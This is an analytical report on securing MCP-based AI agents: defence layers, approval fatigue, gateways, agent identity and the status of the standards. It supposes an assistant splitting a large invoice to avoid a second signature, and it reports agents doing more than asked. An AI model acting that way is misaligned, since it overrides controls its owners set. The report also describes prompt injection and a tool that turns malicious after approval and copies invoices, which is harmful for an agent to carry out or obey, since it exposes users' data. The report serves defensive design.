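*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting an MCP system into six layers according to who controls each one, and giving each of 49 attacks a primary and a secondary defender. The primary defender is the earliest layer with enough authority and information to prevent the attack, and the secondary defender limits the damage if the primary fails.

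They also compared the attacks with 13 existing security products. For each layer, the last column of the table gives the largest share of attacks that any one product covers.

| Layer | Who controls it | An attack it should stop first | Best coverage by one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains the model | Prompt injection | 44% |
| Host | The maker of the application | Theft of passwords and keys | 38% |
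| Client | The developer of the connecting software | Descriptions that oversell a malicious tool | 36% |
| Server | The operator of the tools | Weak login checks | 50% |
| Transport | The operator of the network connection | Interception of messages | 50% |
| Registry | The catalogue that distributes servers | Tool poisoning | 100% |

The worked example is a tool that turns malicious after approval. An owner installs a currency converter from a registry. The registry can examine the tool's description and declared functions, and the owner can approve it, but the converter hasn't yet done anything wrong. A week later, it starts searching for invoices to copy. Its description hasn't changed, so a stored hash of the description still matches. The registry, the primary defender, had no chance to detect the change, so the host is the fallback. If the converter runs on the owner's computer, the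 host can stop it from opening the invoice folder. If it runs elsewhere, the host can inspect only what the converter receives and returns.

The researchers assigned these duties by judging who is in a position to act. They didn't measure how often each attack happens or which layer stops it best, and others could reasonably assign the duties differently. For example, they make the registry the first defence against tool poisoning, while Invariant Labs wants clients to check descriptions for changes. They also make the model provider the first defence against prompt injection, although supporters of fixed rules assume that someone will eventually fool the model.

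The coverage figures are judgements too. A product counts as covering an attack if it is in a position to detect, block or limit it, whether or not it does so reliably. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that existing defences cluster around tools and leave the host, transport and supply chain thinly protected. Their figures support this for the host and for transport, where ten of the 13 products cover nothing, but not for the supply chain, since the registry has the highest coverage of any layer. The paper's tables also conflict. One lists 11 products as covering tool poisoning, a registry attack, while another lists four of the 13 as having no registry coverage.

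None of the 13 products in the detailed table covers false messages planted in the communication between agents, so the owner couldn't buy any of them to protect the exchange with the bookkeeping company.

### People who approve everything

Many designs send the hard cases to the user, which makes the user the last enforcer. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests around the time auto mode launched, and 97% later. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

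Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved commands in advance, and almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new users do, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that they also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped judging each step and started watching the work as a whole.

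*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

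People who review code written by agents may develop similar habits. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for code from GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for three of the four agents. The paper takes the similar increases as a sign that the reviewers changed, and not just one agent's code. But all three agents could have improved over the same period, and the paper warns against causal readings. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry.

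Asking less often seems to help. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents. The difference may be partly because people have more opinions about a plan than about a command, but the 39% rate shows that they read plans. The assistant could therefore show the owner one list of the week's payments, with any new account at the top, instead of a separate request for each invoice.

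Designers can also remove permission requests that don't need a human decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, so part of the work moves from the user to whoever configures it.

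Handing the decision to a reviewing model may also reduce harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

### Defaults, locks and optional rules

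If users won't enforce a policy, someone else has to choose the settings. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA, lists approval fatigue as a separate threat. Its paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) notes that hosts generally let users turn confirmation off. It says organisations that can't accept this risk can lock the setting so that ordinary users can't change it, or have the server ask for confirmation itself.

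The second remedy moves enforcement to the payment company, which has more reason to prevent stolen payments than the maker of a general-purpose chat application. But the server's question reaches the owner through the host, and a host built to approve everything could answer it automatically. A confirmation in the bank's phone app would avoid this because it doesn't pass through MCP.

Locking the setting requires an administrator. Anthropic lets organisations fix a permission mode for all their staff or turn auto mode off, and it initially left auto mode optional for large customers so that their administrators could review the change. A small firm usually has no administrator, so its policy is the default that the host's maker chose, unless the owner changes the settings.

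Letting each company decide whether to enforce checks produces uneven protection, as with MCP's optional tool annotations. A firm that switches from a host that enforces the checks to one that doesn't loses the safeguards, even though its own rules haven't changed. Making checks mandatory would prevent this, but only for checks that suit every product that conforms to the protocol.

### What the operator of a gateway gains

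A firm with several hosts can send all their traffic through one gateway and apply the same rules to everything. This gives the gateway's operator a lot of power. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a proposed standard for such software, describes gateways that can read every message, remove tools from the list an agent receives and change what passes through. Some are invisible to the client. If one of these removed the payment tool, the assistant would have no way to pay, and the owner might not learn why.

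The operator also gains access to private data. To read encrypted traffic, a gateway has to decrypt it and open a second encrypted connection to the server. The client accepts this only if it trusts the gateway's certificate, and companies typically configure the computers they manage to trust it. Even the new MCP header that carries a tool's name is encrypted in transit, so a gateway that doesn't decrypt the traffic can act only on facts such as which server the client is contacting.

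How much privacy is lost depends on the rule. Enforcing a rule about supplier accounts requires reading the payment request, and tracking whether an account number came from an email requires reading the email as well.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the tools an agent used, the arguments it gave them and the prompts that led to their use, and suggests a gateway as a convenient place to do it. Such a log would help the owner investigate a stolen payment, but it would also put the firm's instructions, supplier details and account numbers in one place, where an intruder or a curious employee of the gateway company could read them. The owner could run the gateway on the firm's own computer, but would then have to maintain it.

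A firm that dislikes its gateway operator's rules may find it hard to switch to another. Gaikwad examined 12 gateways in early 2026 and found that none could replace another without changes to the client's or server's configuration. They differed, for example, in how they handled logins, failures and tools with the same name. The survey covered only publicly documented products that were easy to find, but it gives even people who want the checks to stay outside MCP a reason to support a common standard.

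### Whose policy applies

People often want different things from the same agent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated approving every action, while the company thought letting them skip approval was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One person may also want different policies for different kinds of work. One engineer now uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him.

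An employer's permission also doesn't establish what the user wants. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said agents had done more than asked while staying within the workspace the participants had allowed. Those actions would not have violated an employer's rule about folders.

As the model's maker, Anthropic sets the outer limits in auto mode, employers can tighten them, and users decide the rest. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Employers can add similar bans. Auto mode also sets aside a user's earlier rules if they would let the agent run arbitrary code.

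This works because one company makes the model, the host and the reviewer. When thousands of companies share a protocol, no single company makes all three. The protocol's maintainers could write one policy for everyone, which would be simple to test but would rarely fit. A ban on paying new accounts might suit a firm with a few regular suppliers, but it would stop an insurer from paying claims.

The protocol could instead carry several policies, each labelled with its author, and leave the host or gateway to combine them. The simplest method is to apply every ban, as Muruaga's scheme does when one agent delegates to another. But this lets anyone in the chain block the work, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between duties. Suppose the owner's insurer requires a full record of the assistant's prompts, while a customer's contract forbids keeping that customer's details. Choosing the stricter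 rule can't satisfy both, so someone has to decide which takes priority, a problem that Watson and colleagues only outlined for the Superego agent's personal constitutions.

Delegation makes this harder. The bookkeeping company may have promised other clients to pay all invoices within a day, while the owner wants payments to new accounts held until someone has phoned the supplier. A2A could carry the owner's condition in a message, but the bookkeeping company would still have to apply it. A contract between the two firms would probably ensure that better than a protocol field.

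### Knowing which agent is acting

Software can apply the right policy only if it knows which agent is acting and for whom. NIST argued in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. This would help with the caller identity confusion that Huang and colleagues found, in which a server accepts one agent's request based on another's authorisation.

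The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check that identity before every critical operation, and the operator could revoke it if someone altered the agent. If the bookkeeping company adopted this, the owner could at least verify that the company hadn't replaced the promised model with a cheaper one.

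Identity is also one of five priorities in the roadmap that followed the July release of MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that authorisation in MCP assumes a person approves access in a browser, but many callers are now programs acting for someone who isn't present. The maintainers plan to build on existing login standards. One ties an access token to a secret key, so a thief can't use the token without the key. Another lets an agent exchange its token for one with narrower permissions before it passes work on.

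A hijacked assistant would still present a valid identity, so these measures can't show that a payment is right. They do make it possible to apply the owner's policy and to find out afterwards which agent broke it.

The roadmap also affects who writes future rules. Proposals within the five priority areas get faster review and are most likely to be accepted. The other four areas cover messaging, transport, MCP's basic functions, and developer kits. A proposal for checking whether an action suits the user doesn't clearly fit any of them, so it would have to compete for the maintainers' remaining time.

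### What is binding and what is advice

Most of what standards bodies and governments had published on agent protocols by early December 2026 is advice, consultation or work in progress.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification, July 2026 | Published standard | Products that claim to conform |
| MCP roadmap | Plan for future work | Nobody |
| Gaikwad's draft on gateways, August 2026 | Individual submission to the IETF | Nobody unless they claim to conform |
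| Syed's draft on MCP security, June 2026 | Individual submission to the IETF | Nobody |
| Coalition for Secure AI papers, 2026 | Industry advice | Nobody |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity, February 2026 | Consultation | Nobody |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |

The specification makes some rules mandatory, such as the one on labels from untrusted servers, but only recommends others, such as letting a person refuse a tool call.

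The two Internet-Drafts use the same language of "must" and "should", but anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF hasn't adopted either one. Gaikwad's draft explicitly places no requirements on MCP or its maintainers. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) gives server developers sensible advice, such as treating every argument in a tool call as untrusted and limiting file tools to the folders they need. But the draft expired on 3 December 2026, and one of its rules was already out of date. It forbids servers to process a tool call before the opening handshake is complete, but the July revision removed that handshake. A server that followed the rule literally would refuse every call from an up-to-date client.

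The Coalition for Secure AI's MCP paper is broader, covering nearly 40 threats in twelve categories. It says organisations "must" verify a server's signature before installing it and keep a list of approved servers, but the coalition has no power to require this. The paper excludes legal compliance and covers alignment problems only where they affect security, so it helps more against the thief than against an assistant that splits invoices on its own initiative.

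The US government's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) mainly asks questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and how much support companies see for MCP. NIST's page for the project, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still asks for views on whether a practical demonstration would be useful. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term these agencies now use where others write AI.)

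The most concrete official guidance concerns agents that cause harm without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, notifying the government and verifying containment before restarting an agent. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. An assistant's splitting of a large invoice to avoid the second signature could qualify, but the thief's payment wouldn't, because an attacker directed it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

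None of these documents makes anyone responsible for comparing a supplier's account number with the one on file. A bank or payment company could take on that duty for its own server without waiting for a standard. Otherwise the owner has to write the rule and find software that will apply it.
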